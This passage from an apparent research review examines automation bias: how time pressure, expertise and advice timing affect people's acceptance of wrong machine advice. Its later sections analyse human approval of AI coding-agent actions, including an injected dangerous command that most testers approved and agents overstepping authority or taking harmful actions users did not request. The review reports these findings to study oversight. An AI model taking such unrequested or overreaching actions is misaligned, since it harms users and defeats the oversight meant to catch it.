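In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez, Cummings and colleagues (2009) directly varied the time people had to assign missiles to missions. They analysed results from 16 participants, mostly MIT students. Participants could make the assignments by hand or ask the computer for a plan that would meet the basic requirements but was usually not the best possible.

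In one session, participants had five minutes to finish. In the other, new orders reversed the priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving a minute and a half to revise the plan. The odds of a participant making more use of the automation were about twice as high in the session with new orders (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42).

The new orders also gave participants a second planning problem, so they may have asked for help for that reason rather than because they were rushed. The experimenters could have separated these explanations by adding a session with new orders but plenty of time to respond.

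Boussemart and colleagues also counted three common sequences of mouse actions and found no significant change in how people solved the problem, but they had so few participants that they could easily have missed one. Several participants said afterwards that they should have used the automation after the new orders arrived but had been under too much pressure to think clearly. Time pressure can therefore lead to disuse of automation as well as overreliance on it.

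People who asked for a plan also didn't necessarily accept it uncritically. The best performer in the hurried session asked for a plan and then improved it by changing two assignments. The computer's plans always met the basic requirements, so the experiment could not test whether hurried people accept plans that don't.

Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) varied the reliability of an automated aid that people used to look for targets in a simulated unmanned-aircraft task. People in a hurry depended more on the aid, which improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and harmed it when the aid was unreliable. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes a similar result from Rice and Keller. People with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone, while hurried people followed it and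 did at least as well as the aid.

Relying more on an aid can be sensible when time pressure makes people's own judgement worse. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* cites an experiment in which people who saw faces for only 0.2 seconds matched them with about 60% accuracy, compared with nearly 90% when they had two seconds. If a face-recognition system were right 85% of the time, people with 0.2 seconds should generally follow it, while those with two seconds should generally trust their own judgement. To show that time pressure increases automation bias, researchers have to find that hurried people follow wrong advice more often than their loss of accuracy justifies.

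### Why the luggage results look different

Rieger and Manzey (2022) gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-rays of luggage, alone or with an aid of high or low reliability. Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone. These results seem to conflict with the finding that time pressure makes people use a good aid more and so perform better.

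Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, cite the luggage experiments as a case where people rely less on automation when time is short. However, accuracy is a poor guide to reliance, because a hurried screener can rely more on an aid and still get fewer bags right. Suppose the aid is right about 90% of bags, while a screener working alone is right about 80% with enough time and 70% in a hurry. An unhurried screener who follows the aid on a random 40% of bags gets 84% right, while a hurried screener who follows it on a random 60% gets 82% right.

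Rice's participants and the luggage screeners could therefore both have relied more on their aids under time pressure, with different effects on accuracy. The effect depends on how much of the aid's good advice people ignored when they had more time, and on how much worse their own judgements become when they are rushed.

In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation*, Tatasciore and Loft studied how accurately people use a decision aid, which is closer to reliance than to automation bias. They tested whether a more transparent aid could reduce the harm that time pressure does to this accuracy when people manage uninhabited vehicles. Inaccurate use includes both rejecting good advice and accepting bad advice, but only accepting bad advice would count as automation bias.

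*Offloading Score* (2026) calls the evidence that time pressure increases reliance on external tools "robust", and uses this assumption to test a new measure of reliance on AI. Participants had either one hour or four hours to build a web application, and the measure was expected to give the one-hour group higher scores. Even if it does, an hour of programming is a poor guide to what people do when they have a few seconds to inspect a bag or stop a missile.

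### Pathologists and anchoring

People in a hurry might also follow a machine because of anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first information they receive. Amos Tversky and Kahneman showed in 1974 that even an irrelevant number can pull people's estimates towards it. A hurried person might therefore stay close to a machine's suggestion because they saw it first, even if they did not particularly trust machines.

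Rosbach and colleagues measured automation bias and anchoring separately in 28 people who work with pathology samples, 25 of them pathologists. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they estimated the percentages again with help from an AI system, which was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, a countdown limited them to ten seconds each for half of the images.

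Direct DNA sequencing requires at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true figure. They recorded automation bias when someone who had been correct alone gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong AI estimate. They measured anchoring as how far the person's final estimate had moved from their first estimate towards the AI's.

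Suppose a pathologist estimates 20% alone, then sees an AI estimate of 40% and answers 30%. That is a move of half the distance, which gives an anchoring score of 0.5. If the true figure is 20%, the answer also counts as automation bias because it has crossed the 25% threshold. The two measures therefore overlap, and automation bias in this experiment could be just anchoring that crossed the threshold.

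| Result | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error working alone, in percentage points | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with the AI, in percentage points | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Correct judgements overturned by wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those overturned judgements, in percentage points | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Movement towards the AI, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete) | 0.48 | 0.54 |

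Wrong advice overturned 38 correct judgements, or about 7% of the 560 estimates that participants made with the AI. The chance that wrong advice would overturn a correct judgement was higher than 7%, because the 560 include cases in which the AI was right or the person was already wrong. If 150 of the estimates involved wrong advice and a correct first judgement, for example, the chance would be about 25%.

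Some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI, though. Everyone used it in the second round, so the researchers could not tell how often people would have changed their minds just from seeing the image again. Correct advice also led participants to fix 29 wrong judgements.

Wrong advice overturned correct judgements equally often with and without the countdown, but there were so few cases that the countdown could have raised or lowered the true rate by about four percentage points. The overturned judgements were further from the truth with the countdown, but there were only 19 in each condition, and their errors varied so much that the difference could easily be due to chance.

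The score for movement towards the AI's advice rose significantly, from 0.48 to 0.54 (p = 0.017), but it also counts movement away from the advice. For example, someone who estimates 20% alone and 10% in the second round, when the AI suggests 40%, scores 0.25 even though they moved away from the advice. If hurried estimates vary more, as their larger errors suggest, the countdown could raise the score without making people rely more on the AI.

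The researchers also used a statistical model to estimate how much weight participants gave to the AI. Under the countdown, that weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight of their first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. This method avoids the problem with direction, but a hurried first estimate is a less precise record of what the person thinks, so its weight in the model might fall even if people treated the AI no differently.

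Moving about halfway towards the AI's estimate may be reasonable, because averaging two independent and equally good estimates gives each a weight of 0.5, and participants were more accurate on average with the AI than without it. Inaccurate AI estimates also influenced participants, though less than accurate ones, which is stronger evidence of a bias. Participants with more professional experience relied less on the AI, which suggests that expertise can reduce its influence.

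### Who answers first

Time pressure could lead people to follow a machine's advice because they trust the machine more or because they anchor on whatever judgement came first. Experimenters can separate these explanations by varying whether people see the advice before or after they make their own judgement. If time pressure increases trust, people should follow the advice more often in both cases. If it increases anchoring, they should follow early advice more often and late advice less often.

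*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on emergency medicine, describes two experiments whose results are consistent with anchoring. In one, people who saw the AI's advice at the start were less likely to depart from it when hurried. In the other, people made a decision before seeing the advice, and they were more likely to switch to the AI's answer when they had more time, which is the opposite of what one would expect from Sharkey's argument.

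The luggage experiments fit anchoring less well. When Rieger and Manzey showed the advice first, time pressure harmed performance both with and without an aid. When they showed it after people had inspected the X-ray, time pressure harmed only those without an aid. If hurried people had anchored on their first impressions, late advice should have helped them little. The results may differ because the time limit applied to inspecting the image. Early advice might have distracted people during those few seconds, while later advice could not have.

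The pathology experiment can't settle this. Participants made their own judgements two weeks before the second round, in which they saw the AI's estimate while they studied each image. By then they had probably forgotten most of their earlier answers, so in practice the advice came first.

Asking for a person's own judgement first may also take time that an operator doesn't have. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* reports that, under time pressure, people answered faster when they saw AI advice first than when they saw it afterwards, with similar accuracy. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found that a person's rate of overreliance was a key predictor of their behaviour, and that people who overrelied on AI used the different kinds of assistance differently from others. An average could therefore hide a group who become much more likely to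 accept the AI's mistakes when rushed.

### Time to decide and time to check

Suppose an air-defence operator needs eight seconds to find an aircraft's flight plan and compare it with the label on the screen. The operator can still check if the time limit falls from a minute to ten seconds, but not if it falls to five, and will then probably approve more wrong labels. Those extra mistakes would not be commission errors, because the operator could not have checked the flight plan in time.

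The time-pressure experiments rarely separate these cases. Luggage screeners and pathologists checked the machine by looking at the same image they were judging, so a shorter limit left them less time both to check the machine and to decide. The operators with four aircraft had up to 30 seconds to veto a shot, but they also had other work to do in that time. Cummings reports that Patriot crews had ten seconds.

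The length of a time limit means little without knowing how long the task takes. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports passport control targets of 40 to 70 seconds per passenger, while people without a time limit typically take five or six seconds to match a pair of faces. An officer who accepts a wrong match probably had enough time to compare the faces, unless other checks took up most of the target time.

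A better experiment would present the evidence against the machine separately, measure how long people need to check it, and then set time limits above and below that time. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021), participants moved a mouse to uncover parts of an X-ray, so the computer recorded how much of the image each person had inspected before deciding. The same method, with a hidden flight plan instead of an X-ray, would show whether hurried operators stop checking even when they still have time.

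Until someone runs such an experiment, the evidence supports only part of the argument about fast systems. Hurrying makes people's own judgements less accurate, and in several experiments it also made them rely more on a machine. None of these experiments shows that people who still have time to check accept more wrong recommendations just because they are in a hurry.

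## Experiments on single judgements made with machine advice

Many experiments on machine advice have people judge one case at a time. A person looks at an aircraft, a medical scan or a personnel file, sees a recommendation that is sometimes wrong, and answers. If the person first answers without the recommendation, the experimenter can see whether the recommendation changes a right answer to a wrong one. These experiments can measure commission errors cleanly, but they are little use for studying complacency because participants have nothing to monitor between cases and every recommendation comes with a request for a decision.

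### Identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the US, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained for the task or as still in training, and chose at random whether the advice was right.

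In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The civilians deferred to wrong AI advice more often than the cadets. The error figures below come from the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

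| Result | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, out of all easier rounds with AI advice | 20 of 516 (3.9%) | 143 of 1,592 (9.0%) |
| Estimated chance of doing so when the AI advice was wrong, adjusted for differences between the groups | 8.3% | 18.2% |

Even the last row understates how persuasive wrong advice was, because people whose first answer was already wrong had no correct answer to change. If people were as accurate in the real rounds as in practice, wrong advice overturned about 10% of the cadets' correct first answers and 35% of the civilians'.

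The civilians' practice score is about what guessing between two answers would produce. Someone who is guessing has good reason to follow a system that has supposedly been tested extensively, so many of the civilians' errors may not be bias. The cadets may have resisted wrong advice mainly because they were better at recognising the aircraft. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and still found a difference between the groups, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

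The groups also differed in other ways. The cadets were all at an American academy and took part in 2025, while the civilians came from nine countries and took part in 2022. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI made the cadets more discerning, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as thoroughly tested, but whether the adviser was an AI system or a human made no significant difference. In the nine-country survey, people followed a human slightly more than an AI when both were thoroughly tested, but followed the AI more when both were still in training. These results give little reason to think that people generally defer to a machine more than to a colleague with the same credentials.

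Horowitz and Kahn mainly studied how experience with AI affects reliance on it. They scored people on their familiarity with AI, knowledge of it and experience using it. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the lowest scores, 25% for those with middling scores and 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to people who know a little about AI and overestimate their understanding.

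Those percentages count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so they measure reliance rather than automation bias. Three quarters of the participants also scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the fall was estimated from few high scorers. Better evidence comes from people who had done badly in practice. Among those of them with little AI background, about half of the changes that followed AI advice were improvements, compared with nearly 70% among those with the most. But in the comparison with the cadets, AI background did not significantly predict who would follow wrong advice.

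### Doctors and wrong suggestions

Radiologists have years of training in the judgements they make, unlike civilians who have just learned to recognise an aircraft. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each image, and its suggestions were right for the first ten and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

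| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the images that came with wrong suggestions. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggestion that made an image look more suspicious than it was.

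Some of each difference comes from correct suggestions helping people, so the harm from wrong ones is smaller than the full difference. To measure that harm, researchers need to know how well the same radiologists would have rated the images without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals that included such a baseline. Wrong AI advice lowered their accuracy significantly below the baseline, so at least some of the effect is harm.

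*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cautions against applying the mammogram figures directly to hospitals. The radiologists were advised by a simulated product that had just been right ten times in a row and was then wrong on 30% of the images. A radiologist who used a real product for months would have time to learn what kinds of mistakes it makes, though a more accurate product would give them fewer chances to do so.

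A randomised trial with real patients found no sign that doctors were copying an AI system. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, some consultations had help from a chatbot built on a large language model and others did not. A classifier that used the doctors' notes to tell the two groups apart did little better than chance. The notes also showed no significant differences between the groups in history-taking, physical examination, diagnosis, test ordering or treatment.

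The researchers call this compelling evidence that doctors did not directly adopt the chatbot's assessments, which seems too strong. If the chatbot usually reached the same conclusion the doctor would have reached alone, the notes would look similar even if the doctor had copied it. Commission errors occur only when the advice is wrong, and a comparison of all the notes could easily miss a few bad cases. The trial is better evidence that the chatbot did not change medical practice overall than that doctors caught its mistakes.

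### When disagreeing takes more work

Doctors who reject a machine's suggestion usually have to come up with their own answer. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this extra work makes people more willing to accept errors. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review of AI risks, cites the experiment.

The researchers had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. For each table, participants judged whether a figure supposedly extracted by an AI system was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves so that they could control the errors. Half of the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to enter the right one. Everyone saw ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which came with a wrong figure.

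The extra work of entering the right figure made people more reluctant to disagree with the AI, and they marked fewer figures as incorrect. They missed more of the AI's errors, as the researchers had predicted, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%), but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other factors.

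Making one choice take more effort than the other can change which mistakes people make, and this matters if one kind of mistake is worse. An air-defence operator who can approve a launch by pressing a button, but has to type a reason for refusing one, may approve more wrong launches and refuse fewer right ones. More airliners could then be shot down even if the total number of mistakes stayed the same. Management by exception has the same imbalance, because letting the machine act takes no effort.

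Knowledge made a much bigger difference than effort. Participants caught 82% of figures with a typo, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for counting emissions. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants did not help, perhaps because extra pay doesn't help people apply a rule they don't understand.

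Whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong also made no difference. In Manzey's life-support experiment, by contrast, students who had seen the aid fail early on were much less likely to accept a later error. The emissions checkers may have missed some of the early errors, which then could not have reduced their trust in the system.

Some participants had answered a survey about AI a week before the task. Sceptics caught more errors than participants with more favourable attitudes, but also rejected more correct figures. Sceptics were more accurate overall, but this depended on how often the AI was wrong. Suppose a sceptic catches 80% of wrong figures and rejects 20% of correct ones, while an enthusiast catches 60% and rejects 10%. If four of seven figures are wrong, the sceptic gets 80% of answers right and the enthusiast 73%. If only 3% are wrong, the sceptic still gets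 80% right, but the enthusiast gets 89%. Choosing sceptical supervisors could therefore reduce overall accuracy when the aid is rarely wrong, although it might still be worthwhile if missed errors are much more harmful than false alarms.

### Advice that fits what people already believe

Some experiments have found no general tendency to defer to machines. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc asked people in the Netherlands to make decisions about teachers' contracts. Participants saw a prediction of each teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other evidence that contradicted it. They did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in either the first study, with 605 people, or the second, with 904.

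The second study also varied the teachers' names to suggest different ethnic backgrounds. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance for a teacher with a Moroccan-sounding name than for one with a similar score and a Dutch-sounding name. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype or other prior belief. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person again made no significant difference.

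A third study tested 1,345 civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but the study had no group of civil servants who were unaware of the scandal, so civil servants may instead be less prone to selective adherence regardless of it.

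*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) describes two studies of other professionals that suggest confirmation bias. Selten and colleagues gave 124 police officers descriptions of burglaries, robberies and stabbings, with AI recommendations that either agreed or disagreed with the officers' judgement. Bashkirova and Krpan ran a similar study with 114 participants who made mental health diagnoses. In both studies, people accepted the AI's advice more readily when it matched what they already thought.

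Selective adherence is confirmation bias applied to machine advice, which the operator treats as one more piece of evidence. An operator who expects an attack will accept the label "hostile" quickly but look for reasons to doubt the label "friendly", and so will mainly catch errors that seem surprising. If an aid makes three mistakes in 100 recommendations and two of them fit what the operator expects, an operator who checks only the surprising recommendations will catch at most one.

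People who more readily accept advice that matches their own view aren't always biased, though. Suppose an operator has good reason to be 80% sure that a track is hostile, and an independent aid is right 75% of the time for both hostile and friendly tracks. The probability that the track is hostile rises to 92% if the aid labels it "hostile" and falls to 57% if the aid labels it "friendly", so "hostile" is the better guess either way. If the aid were right 90% of the time, the label "friendly" would lower the probability to 31%, and the operator should change their mind. The police officers and psychologists may have been weighing their own expertise in this way. The teacher experiment is more troubling because a teacher's name isn't a good reason to believe a prediction of poor performance.

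Automation bias and selective adherence also lead to different mistakes. Operators with automation bias follow wrong advice of any kind, while those who adhere selectively follow mainly the wrong advice that fits their expectations and also reject some correct advice that doesn't. An experiment that averages over all the wrong advice could therefore find little automation bias even if people accept certain errors almost every time.

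### Rejecting good advice

People can also lose much of the benefit of a good system by not using its advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases. Physicians who could consult a language model as well as their usual resources scored a median of 76%, compared with 74% for those without the model. The difference was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

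The physicians with the model must have failed to use much of what it could offer. But the scores do not show whether they saw good advice and rejected it, which would be distrust of the machine, or never got good advice because they asked the wrong questions.

Radiologists in the mammogram study more clearly rejected good advice. When the suggestion was right, they still gave the wrong rating about one time in five. This happened in all three experience groups, even though the same people followed most of the wrong suggestions. One person can rely on a machine too much in some cases and too little in others, so their average level of trust is a poor measure of whether they trust it at the right times.

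Distrust can also come from seeing a machine fail. Beck and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, in which people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even though it outperformed humans. However, what people say about a machine does not reliably predict whether they will rely on it. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which radiologists rated advice as lower in quality when it supposedly came from AI, but relied on it anyway.

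Kahn and colleagues report that cadets and civilians rejected good AI advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of the easier rounds with AI advice. These figures appear to include people whose first answer was already right, so they had no reason to change it. If half of the advice was right, the cadets received good advice in 258 of their 516 rounds, and Kahn and colleagues count 229 of those as rejections. But if the cadets were as accurate as they had been during practice, they would have needed to change their answer in only about 59 of the 258 rounds. The figures therefore cannot show that the two groups were equally averse to good advice, or that rejecting good advice was more common than accepting bad advice.

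### The pattern across 35 studies

Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 experiments published between 2015 and April 2025, with 19,774 participants in total. Most found that wrong advice made people less accurate. Professional experience protected people most consistently, but only partly. In a study by Bond and colleagues, for example, wrong automated readings of heart traces reduced accuracy from 85% to 42% among cardiology fellows and from 86% to 27% among other doctors. People were more likely to accept wrong advice when it was hard to check.

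The review is less conclusive about why people accept errors. Romeo and Conti treat automation bias and complacency as the same thing, which makes it harder to tell their causes apart. Some studies counted agreement with wrong advice, some counted every change of answer, and others measured how far people's answers moved towards the advice. These measures can give different results for the same behaviour, as in the pathology experiment.

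Romeo and Conti did not combine the results into an overall estimate of how often people follow wrong advice. Such an estimate would be hard to interpret, since nearly half of the participants came from Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft survey, while many of the medical studies had fewer than 50. Romeo and Conti also excluded conference papers, preprints and qualitative studies, and they acknowledge that their search missed several relevant papers. They found too little research to say how reliance on AI differs between cultures.

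They also try to reconcile the teacher, police and mental health studies with the others, objecting that these three do not explain why people sometimes follow wrong AI advice despite saying they distrust it, as Gaube's radiologists did. But a result from radiologists does not cast doubt on what happened with teachers' contracts. It seems more likely that people defer to machines in some settings and follow their own expectations in others, perhaps depending on how strong those expectations are. A radiologist who is unsure how to rate an image has a weaker expectation than a police officer who has already decided what happened.

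### From single cases to live supervision

Experiments on single judgements are most useful for showing that people accept a machine's mistakes even when they aren't in a hurry. Beck's participants spent an average of about 50 seconds on each of the last seven tables and still missed many errors, especially those they lacked the knowledge to recognise. Giving an operator more time would not help with errors of that kind.

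The error rates are much harder to apply to live supervision. A supervisor may overlook a warning while dealing with something else, but these participants had only one case to consider. Some of Manzey's students accepted a wrong diagnosis without opening all the evidence they needed. Experiments that put the evidence and the advice on one screen remove much of the opportunity for that mistake, so they probably underestimate how often a busy supervisor would make it.

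The timing of the advice also matters. The cadets had to identify each aircraft before they saw any advice, which gave them an answer to defend. An air-defence operator usually sees the machine's label first. Romeo and Conti describe experiments by Agudo and colleagues in which people judged whether a defendant was guilty. Participants were significantly more likely to agree with a wrong AI assessment if they saw it before forming their own view. The cadets' low error rate might therefore not hold for operators who see the label first.

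Other differences could make live supervisors more careful. They know their equipment, they may be able to ask a colleague, and someone could die if they are wrong. They have also seen the machine succeed and fail, while the cadets had only a sentence about how well it had been tested.

A few researchers have begun to study advice during live work. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a voice-based AI system made suggestions while physicians were still gathering information and forming their first ideas about the diagnosis. The researchers reported a sign of overreliance, and noted that most earlier randomised studies had used written cases or structured tasks. A suggestion made during a consultation can influence which questions the physician asks next, so it may affect what evidence the physician sees, and an experiment that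 supplies all the evidence in advance cannot detect this effect.

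## Records, interviews and surveys from working operators

Experimenters know when a machine is wrong because they plan its errors, but in ordinary work an operator may approve a bad recommendation without anyone finding out. Researchers study how people rely on machines at work through incident reports, computer logs and operators' own accounts of their habits. These sources cover real consequences and years of practice, but they rarely record both whether the machine was right and what the operator checked.

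### Incident reports

US pilots can report their own mistakes in confidence to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs. In 1994 Mosier, Skitka and Korte examined reports in which they suspected overreliance on automation, and found a probable monitoring failure in 77% of them. This fits the attention account, but a failure to monitor is also one of the main reasons to suspect overreliance, so the way they chose the reports partly explains the high figure. The database also omits most harmless lapses, because a pilot who forgets to check a setting that happens to be correct has nothing to report.

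Incident reports can show how errors happen but not how often, because they cover only things that went wrong. Hemant Bhana, writing in AeroSafety World (2010), searched ten years of reports from US airline crews for mentions of automation and complacency, and found more than 560. In one common pattern, air traffic control changes the runway late, and the pilots reprogram the flight computer without noticing that it has dropped a height restriction, so the aircraft flies too high or too low. In another, pilots landing on instruments keep following wrong guidance from the automation although other indicators contradict it. Omission and commission errors therefore both occur on real flights.

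People have also begun to report problems with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer autonomously. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 reports, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but the script could contain any code.

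The paper concludes that excessive and uninformative prompts lead users to allow everything. That is plausible, though people who faced just as many prompts and kept reading them don't appear in reports of trouble. Most of these cases also aren't commission errors, because someone who has turned the prompts off isn't accepting a particular recommendation, and someone who sees only the name of a script may lack the information that would contradict it.

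### Logs of overrides and approvals

Logs include the ordinary cases that incident reports leave out. For instance, hospital software warns doctors when a prescription may be dangerous, and records whether they change it or override the warning. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. The clinicians may have been ignoring useful alerts, or they may have been sensibly dismissing unhelpful ones.

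Karen Nanji and colleagues (2014) studied whether doctors at outpatient clinics were right to override alerts. The doctors had overridden about 53% of 157,483 alerts. Reviewers judged that about half of the overrides they examined were appropriate, but the share ranged from 12% for warnings about patients' kidneys to 92% for warnings about allergies.

AI coding agents produce similar records. Anthropic's Claude Code writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. By default, it used to ask for approval before many of its actions, which is management by consent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests, while its earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported 93%. Anthropic does not give the period or the number of requests for either figure, so it is unclear whether users became less careful, the agent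 improved, or the two figures cover different kinds of request.

Both rates also leave out actions that ran without a request for approval. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point turned off these requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). A quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests off. The log may therefore contain few approvals from the people who most dislike reading requests.

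### What an approval rate can show

Anthropic suggests that an approval rate of 97% means many users are clicking by reflex. The rate alone cannot show this. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 950 are right and 50 are wrong. Three very different users could all approve 95% of them:

| What the user does | Actions approved | Wrong actions approved | Right actions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
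| Checks everything and makes no mistakes | 950 | 0 | 0 |
| Approves 500 without looking, then checks the other 500, catching every wrong action but also rejecting 25 right ones | 950 | 25 | 25 |
| Rejects 50 at random | 950 | 47.5 on average | 47.5 on average |

Let *r* be the share of actions that are right, *a* the share of right actions that the user approves, and *b* the share of wrong actions that the user approves. The approval rate is then *r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *b*. Automation bias affects *b*, but a log shows only the overall approval rate. To find *b*, someone has to determine independently which actions were wrong.

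An approval rate higher than the share of right actions proves that users accepted some errors. If only 90% of Claude Code's requests deserved approval, users who approved 97% must have accepted at least seven of every ten wrong ones. If 99.5% deserved it, perfectly careful users would have approved 99.5%, so a 97% rate would not prove that users accepted any errors.

The same problem affects comparisons between kinds of request. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, and suggests that they scrutinise plans more than individual commands. They may well, but a plan is also more likely to differ from what the user had in mind, so plans may deserve rejection more often.

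To get around this, Anthropic introduced a known error. It hired 1,053 testers to work with Claude Code in a test environment, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated check that Anthropic was about to make the default blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. Learned carelessness would produce this pattern, which did not appear in Manzey's life-support experiment. But the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose and might have been more careful at work.

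The error rate also depends on the task. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Those who had to approve each action accepted 96 of the 238 requests in which the agent overstepped its authority, or about 40%. This is less than half the rate among Anthropic's testers. People may have paid more attention because supervision was their main task, but the agent's oversteps may also have been easier to spot.

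Anthropic also examined real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users had chosen which mode to work in, perhaps for different kinds of project, and flagged sessions are not typical, so the gap does not show how much of the harm came from careless approval.

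### Watching people check an agent's work

A log of approvals doesn't show what people did before approving. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) recorded much more of this process in *Looks Fine to Me*, though mostly in a laboratory. They first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, who described accepting plausible output without examining it, sometimes realising only later that they had done so.

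The researchers then had 36 people with at least basic Python programming skills each complete six short programming tasks with an AI agent. Smart glasses recorded where they looked, a watch took physiological measurements, and the computer logged their actions. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had an error that made the supplied tests fail, and in the remaining two it had an error that the tests did not detect. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

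They fixed the silent error in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results. The researchers traced what had gone wrong in the other 43:

| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied tests alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem unrelated to the error | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the error but did not recognise it | 5 |
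| Recognised the error but did not fix it | 4 |

In one task, the agent's billing program ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose the mistake, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should come to zero. Participants did some extra checking in 65 of the 71 tasks, so most of them would have looked diligent in a log of their activity. The main difficulty was knowing what to check, because participants had to think of a test that would produce the evidence, whereas Manzey's students only had to open the right readings.

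Participants also judged their own success poorly. In 34 of the 43 tasks in which they missed or failed to fix the error, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they dealt with the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they didn't. This difference does not prove that more time would have helped, since fixing a noticed error also takes time.

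After seeing their results for the first three tasks, participants made extra checks about as often as before but aimed them better, dealing with 51% of silent errors instead of 28%. A visible failure seemed to help only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This evidence is weak because those 11 tasks came from just six people and some errors were far harder to find than others. By contrast, Manzey's students remained more thorough through about 20 correct diagnoses after an early failure.

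Most of the participants were in their twenties, and they worked on small tasks that one of them called low stakes. The more skilled participants found more errors, and an experienced developer who knows a program well might think of better tests, but the code at work would be much longer.

### What operators say about their checking

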